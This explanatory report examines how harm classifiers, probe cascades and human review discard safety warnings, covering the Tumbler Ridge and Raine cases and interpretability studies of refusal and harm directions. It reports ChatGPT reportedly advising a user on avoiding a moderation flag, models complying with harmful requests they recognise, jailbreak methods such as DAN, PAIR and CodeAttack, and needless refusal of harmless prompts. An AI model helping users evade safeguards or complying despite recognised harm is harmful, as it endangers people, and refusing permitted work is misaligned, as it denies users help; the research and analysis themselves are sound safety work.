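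Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. No attack got detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier two-stage version also withstood attacks in the paid programme, but outside experts got past it with considerable effort and automated tools, so attackers may eventually get past the final version too.

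Google DeepMind's design compares the probe's score with two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if its score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. In between, a Gemini model classifies the prompt, and its classification replaces the score. A prompt just below the upper threshold therefore goes through if Gemini classifies it as harmless, even though a slightly higher score would have been enough to flag it without using Gemini.

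Sending 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash still produced a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. One such combination cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

Used without Gemini, the probe that Kramár and colleagues chose wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts and 7 per cent of harmless questions about security. It missed 9 per cent of short attacks and 26 per cent of attacks spread over several messages. Of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42 per cent and Flash missed 21 per cent. Some of the probe's misses follow from how Kramár and colleagues set its threshold. They chose to count a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed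 attack, because real attacks are very rare.

McKenzie and colleagues built a probe on Llama-3.3-70B as a research prototype. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations raised an alarm, the probe detected 43 per cent of high-stakes ones, and the best language model they tested detected 55 per cent. They conclude that neither is good enough to act alone where a false alarm affects the user, but that a probe can work as a first filter, because its false alarms then use only some computing time.

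Their system sends the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averages the two scores. In their tests, averaging worked more consistently than replacing the probe's score with the language model's, which supports passing on the score, as Anthropic does. Their rule for choosing uncertain cases would need changing before deployment. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. In real traffic, most conversations are low-stakes, so the median conversation would be plainly harmless and the system would send the language model easy cases.

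Some first stages pass on even less than a flag for harm. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a fast first classifier that determines only whether a text is about biology, leaving all judgement of harm to the second stage. This makes it hard to get a harmful request past the first stage by wording it to seem harmless, as long as it is still recognisably about biology, but the second stage also has to process every harmless biology question, including students' homework.

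Combining two detectors' scores helps only if the detectors make different mistakes, and *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two differently prompted copies of one model often make the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two external classifiers agreed more closely than those of their probe and an external classifier. The probe reads the main model's activations, while the classifiers read only the text, which may be why combining the probe with a classifier worked well.

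*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) proposes two thresholds for a probe that watches AI agents for leaks of confidential data. A low threshold sends an action to a reviewer before the agent takes it, and a high one stops the agent. A weak signal can therefore still trigger a review without stopping the agent's work. The reviewer should have information the probe lacks, because a second check of the same input added little.

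### The argument for a strict second stage

Developers who make the second stage strict argue that false refusals drive users away and false alarms overwhelm reviewers. Cunningham and colleagues say that the first system's refusal rate and 23 per cent computing overhead limited its practical use.

In the earlier cascade of a million items, reviewers would have found almost nothing harmful without the second classifier. Monitors that need less compute make the problem worse, because an operator can run many at once. *GateWatch* (2026) describes simple, readable rules that monitor a model's activations, and reports a test with 1,000 of them running at once. If each rule wrongly flagged one harmless text in 1,000, and the errors were independent, 63 per cent of harmless texts would trigger at least one rule. An operator with that many monitors needs a second stage or very high thresholds.

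Guard classifiers raise many false alarms on difficult material. *Exstill* (2026) compares several on 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because they look toxic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5 per cent of them and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 73 and 82 per cent, while the paper's own two models flagged 7 and 15 per cent. False-alarm rates on ordinary traffic are far lower.

Filters can also cause many of the refusals that seem to come from a cautious model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5 on 7,664 test prompts. An outside classifier stopped 794 of them, including 517 labelled harmless in the test sets, and the model itself refused another 790. About half of the refusals therefore came from the filter, and retraining the model to be more helpful would not have prevented those refusals.

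There is little evidence that users leave because of false refusals. SC Media reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, drew more than 30 complaints about wrongly flagged content in April 2026, after the release of Opus 4.7. These complaints show that some users were frustrated, but not whether any of them left, and most people who hit a false refusal probably never report it.

Claude Fable 5 shows that a filter can intervene fairly often and still be usable. At its launch in June 2026, its filters triggered in just under 5 per cent of sessions and caught most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic admitted that this was stricter than ideal. The policy was easier to defend because flagged requests fell back to a weaker model, which serves a student much better than a refusal. A milder response justifies acting on weaker evidence, as when a car eases off the accelerator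 instead of braking hard. The fallback is less helpful to a professional biologist who needs the stronger model.

Developers can also reduce false alarms by improving the detector. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports about 85 per cent fewer biology-related fallbacks after the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for missed cases. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. That result is for the model without its outside filters, but it suggests that caution and usefulness can improve together.

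A fall in false alarms is hard to interpret without the number of missed cases. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes how developers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe and retrained their classifier. False alarms fell by half, but the share of harmful answers the classifier caught also fell, by 17 percentage points, because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe. The developers then paired every safe example with a harmful one on the same prompt, so that the classifier had to learn the difference between them. They also checked 3,107 apparent mistakes by an intermediate version and found that 19 per cent involved a wrong label in the benchmark and 18 per cent a disagreement about policy.

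The same gap affects the case for Anthropic's second stage. For every million requests, the probe escalated 55,000, and the second stage cleared about 54,500 of those. Almost all the cleared requests were probably harmless, but if one in 1,000 was harmful, the system discarded about 54 correct warnings for every 500 requests it refused. The refusal rate would be 0.05 per cent whether or not any of the cleared requests were harmful.

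## Flagged conversations and the decision to intervene

A filter that blocks answers, even repeatedly, may not stop a user who is planning to shoot someone. An adequate response may have to involve a parent, a crisis worker or the police. AI companies use a further series of checks to decide whether to contact any of them, and both people and software can discard a warning during those checks.

### From an automated flag to a phone call

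OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company flags and reviews ChatGPT use. Automated systems, including classifiers that score text for harm, flag a conversation or an account. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They escalate a small number of cases for fuller investigation.

| Step | Who or what decides | Test | Possible result |
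|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Automated systems | Signs of a rule violation or harmful activity | Human review |
| Review | Trained staff | The user broke the rules, or may commit violence | Dismissal, ban or escalation |
| Investigation | Staff with more context and expertise | Structured criteria for serious real-world harm | Decision on referral |
| Call to police | OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Police receive the case |
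| Notice to parents | Automated systems and trained staff | Possible acute distress in a teenager with a linked account | Parents receive a limited warning |

Because a ban depends on what the user has already done and a referral depends on what the user is likely to do next, someone can clearly deserve a ban without meeting the test for a referral. OpenAI says that most of its bans for violence do not lead to a referral.

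OpenAI treats suicidal users differently from users who threaten others. When it publicised its review policy in August 2025, it said reviewers could refer threats against other people to the police. ChatGPT responded to signs of suicidal thinking by offering help inside the chat, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It added the notice to parents that autumn, and in April 2026 it announced a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact in advance.

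### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a young person in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Human reviewers examined the account. OpenAI considered telling the police but decided against it, and banned the user. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after her name became public. It then discovered that she had been using a second account.

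These facts are undisputed, and most of them appear in a letter to the Canadian government from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy. She wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was its standard for a referral. Tech Newsday's *Canada 'disappointed' as OpenAI fails to offer new safety protocols* reports that roughly a dozen employees had debated whether to call the RCMP.

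The dispute is about what those employees recommended and who made the decision. British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026, alleging that the review team recommended a referral and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). People who were at the school had filed thirty lawsuits earlier that month, alleging that officials responsible for public relations, including the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team.

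*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision. Kwon also denied that political or public relations concerns play any role in such decisions, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. In the quoted statement, he does not say whether the investigators recommended calling the police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for the failure to alert the police, but that apology does not amount to an admission that anybody overruled the staff.

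No court had ruled on these allegations by early December 2026. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 3 December, the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives.

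The logs should make it easier to judge how clear the warning was in June 2025, if readers separate the messages reviewers had then from those in the second account. They can't show who declined to pass the warning on, so establishing that would take internal messages or testimony.

### Credible but not imminent

Both sides could be right about the central decision. The plaintiffs allege that investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people". OpenAI's standard required a threat to be both credible and imminent, and the attack came eight months later. Reviewers who judged in June that the danger was real but not immediate may have been correct on both points, and the standard would still have ruled out a call. In that case, the signal was discarded because of the standard. If the investigators thought the case met the standard and a manager refused anyway, the manager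 discarded the signal.

The distinction affects which fix would work. A looser standard would have changed the result in the first case, but it might have changed nothing in the second, because a manager who can overrule the investigators under one standard can do so under another.

Imminence is also an odd test to combine with a ban. It can make sense for someone who will keep watching, such as a therapist who sees the patient again next week and can call the police if things get worse. Closing the account protected OpenAI's service from misuse, but it also meant that no later message there could show an attack getting closer, which a later referral would have depended on.

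O'Leary says OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She writes that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. We can infer little from this about how many false alarms the revised system would raise, as with Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash with newer software.

O'Leary wrote in the letter of 26 February 2026 that the work on the criteria had begun "several months ago", so at least some of the changes probably came before the shooting. If OpenAI had then rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old standard, it might have referred this one in time. A company that stores the cases it doesn't refer can recheck them whenever the threshold changes. The Logic reports that the Canadian government later told OpenAI to revisit a year of messages flagged for safety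 reasons, and that Altman said reassessments were already under way.

It is uncertain whether a call to the police in June would have prevented the attack. British Columbia's lawsuit says that it could have. The police had dealt with the shooter before and had removed firearms from her home, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026). Officers who knew that history might have taken the chats far more seriously than OpenAI could. They might also have visited her eight months before the attack, found no grounds to act and left.

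The police history is still a good argument for passing the warning on. OpenAI knew about the chats and the police knew about the guns, so each had only part of the evidence. The two detectors were in the same position: their combined readings would have stopped the car, but each reported "no". A company that shares evidence only when its own is conclusive will miss cases where the evidence is split in this way.

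The second account may have been a separate failure. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but it did not find this one. The journalist Mark Follman, who reviewed large parts of the chat history for *Mother Jones*, reports that ChatGPT advised her on avoiding another flag. Follman told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, that OpenAI had not told him whether its systems ever flagged the second account. OpenAI therefore either missed the hazard on that account or discarded a second warning, even though the user's record should have made the second decision easier.

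### The scores in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Their law firm, Edelson PC, also represents families from Tumbler Ridge. Its *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* describes the Raine case as the first major wrongful-death lawsuit against the company.

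The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored Raine's messages as he sent them and flagged 377 for self-harm. Of those, 181 had a confidence score above 50 per cent, and 23 had one above 90 per cent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The complaint also says that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. It alleges that no score stopped a conversation or triggered an emergency procedure.

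If those figures are right, the failure occurred because the scores had no strong action attached to them, as when a filter's settings assign no response to a whole category of harm. A badly chosen threshold wouldn't explain it, because 23 messages would have cleared almost any threshold. The complaint also says the system missed one hazard, scoring a photograph from Raine's last day at zero for self-harm.

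It matters whether the scoring happened in real time, as claimed. Scores computed afterwards would show that OpenAI had a tool that could detect the danger, but not that ChatGPT had detected it during the conversations.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its November 2025 response, it said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had a long history of suicidal thoughts, and that he had broken the terms of use, including by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. The repeated advice means that the system did not ignore the danger altogether. But suggesting a helpline is a first response, suited to a single worrying message, and is much harder to defend as the response to the three-hundredth, after the weekly count of such messages has risen several times over.

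According to the complaint, the product kept self-harm flags inside the chat, so no reviewer had to decide whether to act on Raine's messages. People had instead made one decision in advance for every user, without seeing any particular teenager's messages. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff saw the flagged account and debated it. Hiring better reviewers might help in a case like that, but it would not help when a flag never reaches a reviewer.

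A reviewer can also wrongly dismiss a correct alarm, as a remote worker did by telling a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. Sending every self-harm flag to a person would be very difficult anyway. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is probably far more than reviewers could keep up with.

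OpenAI responded to the lawsuit with a blog post acknowledging that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It later added parental controls that allow a new response to some of these signals. If the system and human reviewers detect possible acute distress, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may receive a warning. The warning contains only what parents need to keep the teenager safe, and they can't read the conversations.

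Warning a teenager's parents is a milder response than calling the police and can depend on weaker evidence, but it does not help if the parents never linked their account to the teenager's. It may also harm a teenager whose distress comes from the parents. That risk is a reason to keep a human reviewer, even though review delays the warning.

### How much evidence should a police report require?

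The main argument for a lower threshold is that a missed threat can do far more harm than a mistaken report. Eight people died at Tumbler Ridge, while a mistaken report may give an innocent user an unpleasant afternoon. By the earlier rule, that difference justifies a referral even when the probability of real danger is very low. OpenAI also doesn't have to establish that the danger is real before making a referral, since the police can investigate further and OpenAI can't.

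Attackers are so rare, however, that even a careful reviewer would mostly report harmless people. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 100 of them will discuss an attack this year that they intend to carry out. Two reporting standards might perform as follows.

| Standard | Attackers reported | Harmless users reported |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 500 (one in a million) |
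| Loose | 80 | 25,000 (one in 20,000) |

The loose standard leads to reports on 40 more attackers and 24,500 more harmless users. If the police stop a quarter of the attackers reported to them, there are 2,450 more mistaken reports for each additional attack prevented.

That might be worthwhile if the police only check each name against their records. It is harder to justify if they send armed officers to 2,450 homes, including those of people in a mental health crisis, because such visits can end in injury or death. The right threshold therefore depends on what the police do with a report, which the company doesn't control and may not know. After the shooting, OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

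Error rates for reports about violence are hard to find. The nearest comparison is reports of child sexual abuse images, which technology companies have made for years. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found in 2022 that Irish police had confirmed about 20 per cent of the 4,192 such reports they received in 2020 and judged about 11 per cent to be false alarms. Reports about threats would probably be wrong more often, because intent is harder to judge than an image. A novelist, a frightened student and a future attacker could all ask similar questions about a school shooting.

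Privacy is a reason not to lower the threshold, even when every report is correct. To find the few users it reports, a company has to scan everybody's conversations and let staff read some of them. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes how furious many users were when OpenAI disclosed this in 2025. Online anger doesn't show that anyone stopped confiding in ChatGPT, but if users did, that would matter for safety as well as privacy. If more reporting doubled the response rate after detection but led half of the dangerous users to hide their plans, the share of hazards that get a response would not change, and those users would also lose any chance of being talked out of their plans.

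Psychotherapy provides some evidence that this can happen. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many US states later adopted duties to warn. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared states with and without a mandatory duty and estimated that it raised homicides by about 5 per cent, perhaps because patients disclosed less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. Homicide rates vary between states for many reasons, so one estimate can't settle the matter, but assuming that a duty to report can only save lives is risky.

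On balance, the evidence supports dropping the imminence requirement when the company is about to ban a user, because the company will have no later chance to notice a change. The evidence gives much less support to reporting people when there is weaker reason to think they are dangerous at all. Both changes lower the bar for a referral, so they are easy to confuse, but the first would apply only to users whom trained staff already consider a credible threat.

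### A duty to warn, and who should apply it

*Tarasoff* is also the obvious legal precedent for the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. As the lawyer Lee explains, British Columbia's claim rests on what OpenAI knew beforehand, not on the idea that a chatbot carried out the shooting. The analogy with therapy is incomplete because a therapist has a professional relationship with one patient and the training to assess them, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. The analogy is closer once staff have read a particular person's messages and debated whether to call the police.

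The *Tarasoff* case shows that calling the police may not prevent harm. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. He killed Tatiana Tarasoff about two months later, and nobody had warned her or her family.

A duty that begins when a company learns of a threat could also encourage companies to send fewer flags to human reviewers, since a company that knows of fewer threats could face less liability. No one would then read signals that reviewers now weigh and sometimes wrongly reject. A law could avoid this by setting minimum standards for detection and review as well as for reporting. The Government of British Columbia has called for Canada-wide reporting thresholds for all AI companies, which would at least keep a firm from gaining users by promising to report less.

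Critics of OpenAI care as much about who decides as about the threshold. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, objects that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, as saying after he met with the company that internal review alone was not enough. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic in Ottawa, describes talks about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to report them to the police.

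Outside experts would have no commercial reason to keep a case quiet, and they could apply one standard to several companies. But they would have a reason to over-report, since the public would blame them if they failed to report someone who then carried out an attack, and would seldom hear about a needless police visit. They would also see only the conversations that a company's software and reviewers had already passed on to them.

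## Harmful intent recognised inside a model that complies anyway

A court can ask OpenAI's reviewers what they thought of a flagged account and why they did or didn't act. If a language model recognises that a request is harmful but answers it anyway, the gap between recognition and action lies between the layers of one network. Researchers have to infer that gap from the model's activations, which can hold information that the model never uses.

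### A direction for harm and a direction for refusal

The language model Qwen 2.5 7B has 3,584 activations per token at each layer, which researchers treat as a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. To find the direction in that space that corresponds to harm, they run the model on harmful and harmless requests, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

v = (m₁ − m₀) / |m₁ − m₀|

Here m₁ is the average for harmful requests and m₀ is the average for harmless ones. The division gives v a length of 1. A new request with activations h gets the score h · v, which is the projection of h onto v, or how far h lies along that direction.

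In an invented two-dimensional example, harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, −1). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). Projected onto v, the harmful average scores 5.2 and the harmless average scores 0.2. A new request at (4, 1) scores 3.8, which is above the midpoint of 2.7, so it falls on the harmful side.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used this method to find a direction that controls refusal. Adding it to the activations made chat models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. The comparison does not establish that this direction represents harm, because well-trained models refuse nearly all the harmful requests and answer nearly all the harmless ones. The two averages therefore differ in both harmfulness and refusal.

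Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that models had accepted and harmless ones that models had refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped requests by harmfulness, so accepted harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that chat software adds, the activations grouped requests by whether the model would accept or refuse them, so the same requests lay closer to other accepted ones. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

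Pushing a model's activations along either the harm direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a request could cause harm. For a request to make a cake, the normal answer was "No". Pushing along the harm direction changed it to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction left it unchanged. For a request to make a bomb, the normal answer was "Certainly", and pushing along the refusal direction changed it to "No", which is wrong. The refusal direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever those words mean in context.

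A reader of the online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at this shallower level. That makes it harder to treat the direction as the model's decision. However, the harm direction changed the model's judgement of harm, while the refusal direction did not.

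### Requests that score as harmful and still get an answer

Li and Harris looked for the same separation in their study of models that skip layers, training one probe per layer to detect harmful intent at the last token of the input. The probe at layer 16 of 32 reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.946, which means it scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time. Guessing would do so half the time. AUROC does not depend on any one threshold, so it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the probe would flag at a particular threshold.

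Li and Harris also found that 62 of 200 harmful requests had a positive danger margin at layer 20, meaning that they fell on the harmful side of the boundary, and still ended in a harmful answer. If a positive margin counts as registering the hazard, these are 62 discarded signals. We can't calculate the response rate after detection without knowing how many of the 200 had a positive margin. It would be 69 per cent if all of them did, but 38 per cent if only 100 did. The count also appears to come from a layer-skipping version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which complied with harmful requests far more often than the ordinary model.

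Li and Harris tested the effect of skipping single later layers. In one test, the prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, and the layer-16 probe rated it as strongly harmful. The model refused when layer 21 ran and complied when it was skipped. The probe's reading was the same in both cases because layer 21 comes after layer 16.

Skipping layers did much of its damage while the model was reading the request. On one test set, restoring all the skipped layers only during reading cut harmful answers from 42 to 10 per cent, while restoring them only during writing cut harmful answers to 36 per cent. But restoring them only during reading also raised refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from 12 to 28 per cent. Restoring them in both phases cut harmful answers to 8 per cent and refusals of the harmless prompts to 7 per cent.

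Part of this may be because skipping layers makes the model worse at judging requests in general. The layer-skipping version needlessly refused 12 per cent of the XSTest prompts, against 4 per cent for the full model. If skipping had only blocked a harm signal from triggering refusal, needless refusals should have fallen, or at least not tripled.

### Training the two signals to rise together

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B during successful attacks by three published methods, called DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack.

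| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weak |

Only the DAN jailbreak fits the simple description of a model that recognises a harmful request and complies anyway. With PAIR, the harm signal appeared only after the model had started answering, and with CodeAttack the model largely missed the hazard. The PAIR result is also hard to reconcile with reading the refusal direction as a decision, because the model complied while the refusal signal was present.

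The signals during the answer also need some caution, because by then the model is processing harmful text it has already written, which should make harm easier to detect. Chua and colleagues also measured each attack at the token where its signals peaked.

HARC, their remedy, trains a small set of added weights. For a harmful request, it penalises the model by

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

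where p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the activations and the two directions, and m is the level that both should reach. If m were 0.5, a request with a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 would incur a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the weak refusal signal. For harmless requests, training penalises any positive signal in either direction. The same rules apply to the opening of the answer. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

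The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal training uses the same examples as HARC, DPO trains on preferred and rejected answers, and RepBend alters the activations more broadly.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded, average of four | CodeAttack alone | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Refusal training | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 15.7% | 48.8% |
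| RepBend | 7.8% | 29.5% | 87.8% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| HARC and DPO | 1.5% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

RepBend shows that attacks are easy to stop if needless refusals don't matter. It cut successful attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B to 2 per cent, but the model then refused every harmless prompt in both over-refusal tests. HARC cut successful attacks on the same model from 63 to 13 per cent while also reducing needless refusals. HARC left general ability about the same on both models, and it also worked on versions with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

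On Llama, HARC slightly raised refusals in a second over-refusal test, from 7.4 to 8.1 per cent, and adding DPO raised them to 19.5 per cent. Someone with access to the weights can undo HARC's training with modest retraining, and Chua and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who know how it works.

HARC helped least against CodeAttack, as expected, because it strengthens the link between recognition and refusal, and the model recognises little of the harm in this attack. This may be weak evidence for that explanation, though, since DPO did better against the same attack on Llama without using either direction. The comparison with refusal training also doesn't isolate the effect of coupling, because refusal training lacked the term that preserves harmless answers. That term alone might explain much of the difference in needless refusals.

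### Different weights for recognising harm and producing it

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the separation in a model's weights. They gave each weight W the score

I = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the negative log-probability of a given harmful answer. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make that answer less likely. They zeroed the weights with the most strongly negative scores, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

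Zeroing between 0.0005 and 0.001 per cent of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers. The models could still mostly detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Zeroing a random set of similar-sized weights had no such effect. Weights chosen for their role in writing malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so the models seem to use some of the same weights to produce different kinds of harmful text.

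The pruned models refused more harmless questions about finance. They also often refused when asked only to judge or explain a request, so Orgad and colleagues had to set refusal aside to measure those abilities. Retraining on harmful examples largely brought harmful answers back, which suggests the knowledge was still there.

If recognising harm and producing it depend on largely different weights, one can fail while the other works. This makes it more plausible that safety signals are discarded inside a model. It doesn't show that a signal was discarded in any particular harmful answer, since the model may recognise harm only when asked.

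### Refusal scores that collapse at the end of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which adds more steps at which a signal can be lost. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted refusal score rose to about the same plateau as in well-aligned models, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning. Well-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

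They traced the drop to a small share of the attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Switching off the 3 per cent of heads that lowered the score most brought harmful answers below 10 per cent. Two of the models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had given harmful answers to about 32 per cent of the requests in one test set.

The drop was also useful for choosing training examples. Yin and colleagues picked the 700 requests with the largest drops from a set of about 40,000. Training on those alone cut the two models' harmful answers to 5 and 3 per cent, compared with 2.5 and 1 per cent for the full set, and lowered their scores on a general knowledge test by at most one percentage point. Because 700 examples would probably not have been enough to teach the models what harm is, they probably recognised it already.

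It is less clear that the plateau is an intention to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) measured how well activations separate reasoning that ends in refusal from reasoning that ends in compliance. The separation was high at the first token, low through the middle and high again at the end. A probe score that stays high through the middle regardless of outcome may reflect the harmful subject more than a plan to refuse. The probe's training data also suggest this, because its examples of refusals came from harmful requests and its examples of ordinary answers came from everyday conversations.

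A sudden fall at one token may also have a harmless cause. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that, as models begin to reason, their deep layers favour words like "Okay" over words like "Sorry". This happened whether or not the model later refused, so the shift partly reflected how models start their reasoning.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), researchers had models answer the same request repeatedly, first with fresh reasoning each time and then with the reasoning held fixed. Fixing the reasoning reduced the variation in how harmful the answers were by 38 to 93 per cent, depending on the model. Much of the outcome was therefore settled in the written reasoning, before the closing tokens where Yin and colleagues found the cliff.

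### Hazards missing from medical advice

Medical messages can test this problem without an attacker, because a patient who describes an emergency wants the model to act on it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages, of which a panel of physicians judged 144 to describe a hazard. The model's advice flagged 65 of these (45 per cent). A probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.982, and Basu and colleagues describe the difference as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action.

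That subtraction mixes two measures, since an AUROC is not the share of hazards detected. The researchers' other figures allow a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 385 of the 400 messages correctly, so even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144, or 90 per cent. The model's 45 per cent is too low, because the researchers searched its advice for set phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice worded differently. A better search raised the figure to 73 per cent. This leaves a gap of at least 17 points, which is still worrying in a triage tool.

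It is harder to tell what the probe detected. Physicians invented half of the messages, and 66 per cent of those contained a hazard, compared with 6 per cent of the other half, which were real messages from patients' records. A probe that only distinguished invented messages from real ones would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.83 without using any medical information. The actual probe already scored 0.964 at the first layer, where the network has done very little processing of the text, so it may have relied mostly on vocabulary and style.

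Basu and colleagues also tried to use the signal to improve the advice. In a second model, Steerling-8B, they adjusted concepts linked to hazards, which corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Adjusting random concepts had about the same effect. In Qwen, amplifying 20 hazard-related features changed nothing. The best method pushed activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones, and corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards while losing 4 of 65 detections. These counts exclude harmless messages, so a method that made the model report hazards more often, even where there were none, could also score well.

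Other clinical studies compare what models write in one place with what they recommend in another:

- *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) put the same case to a model in six languages, 30 times each. Average severity ratings stayed between 7.7 and 8.0, but the model recommended the emergency room in 30 per cent of English runs and in none of the Hindi or Japanese ones.
- In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), models' reasoning about cancer cases mentioned the correct next step, but their final decision left it out, in 3 to 9 per cent of items.
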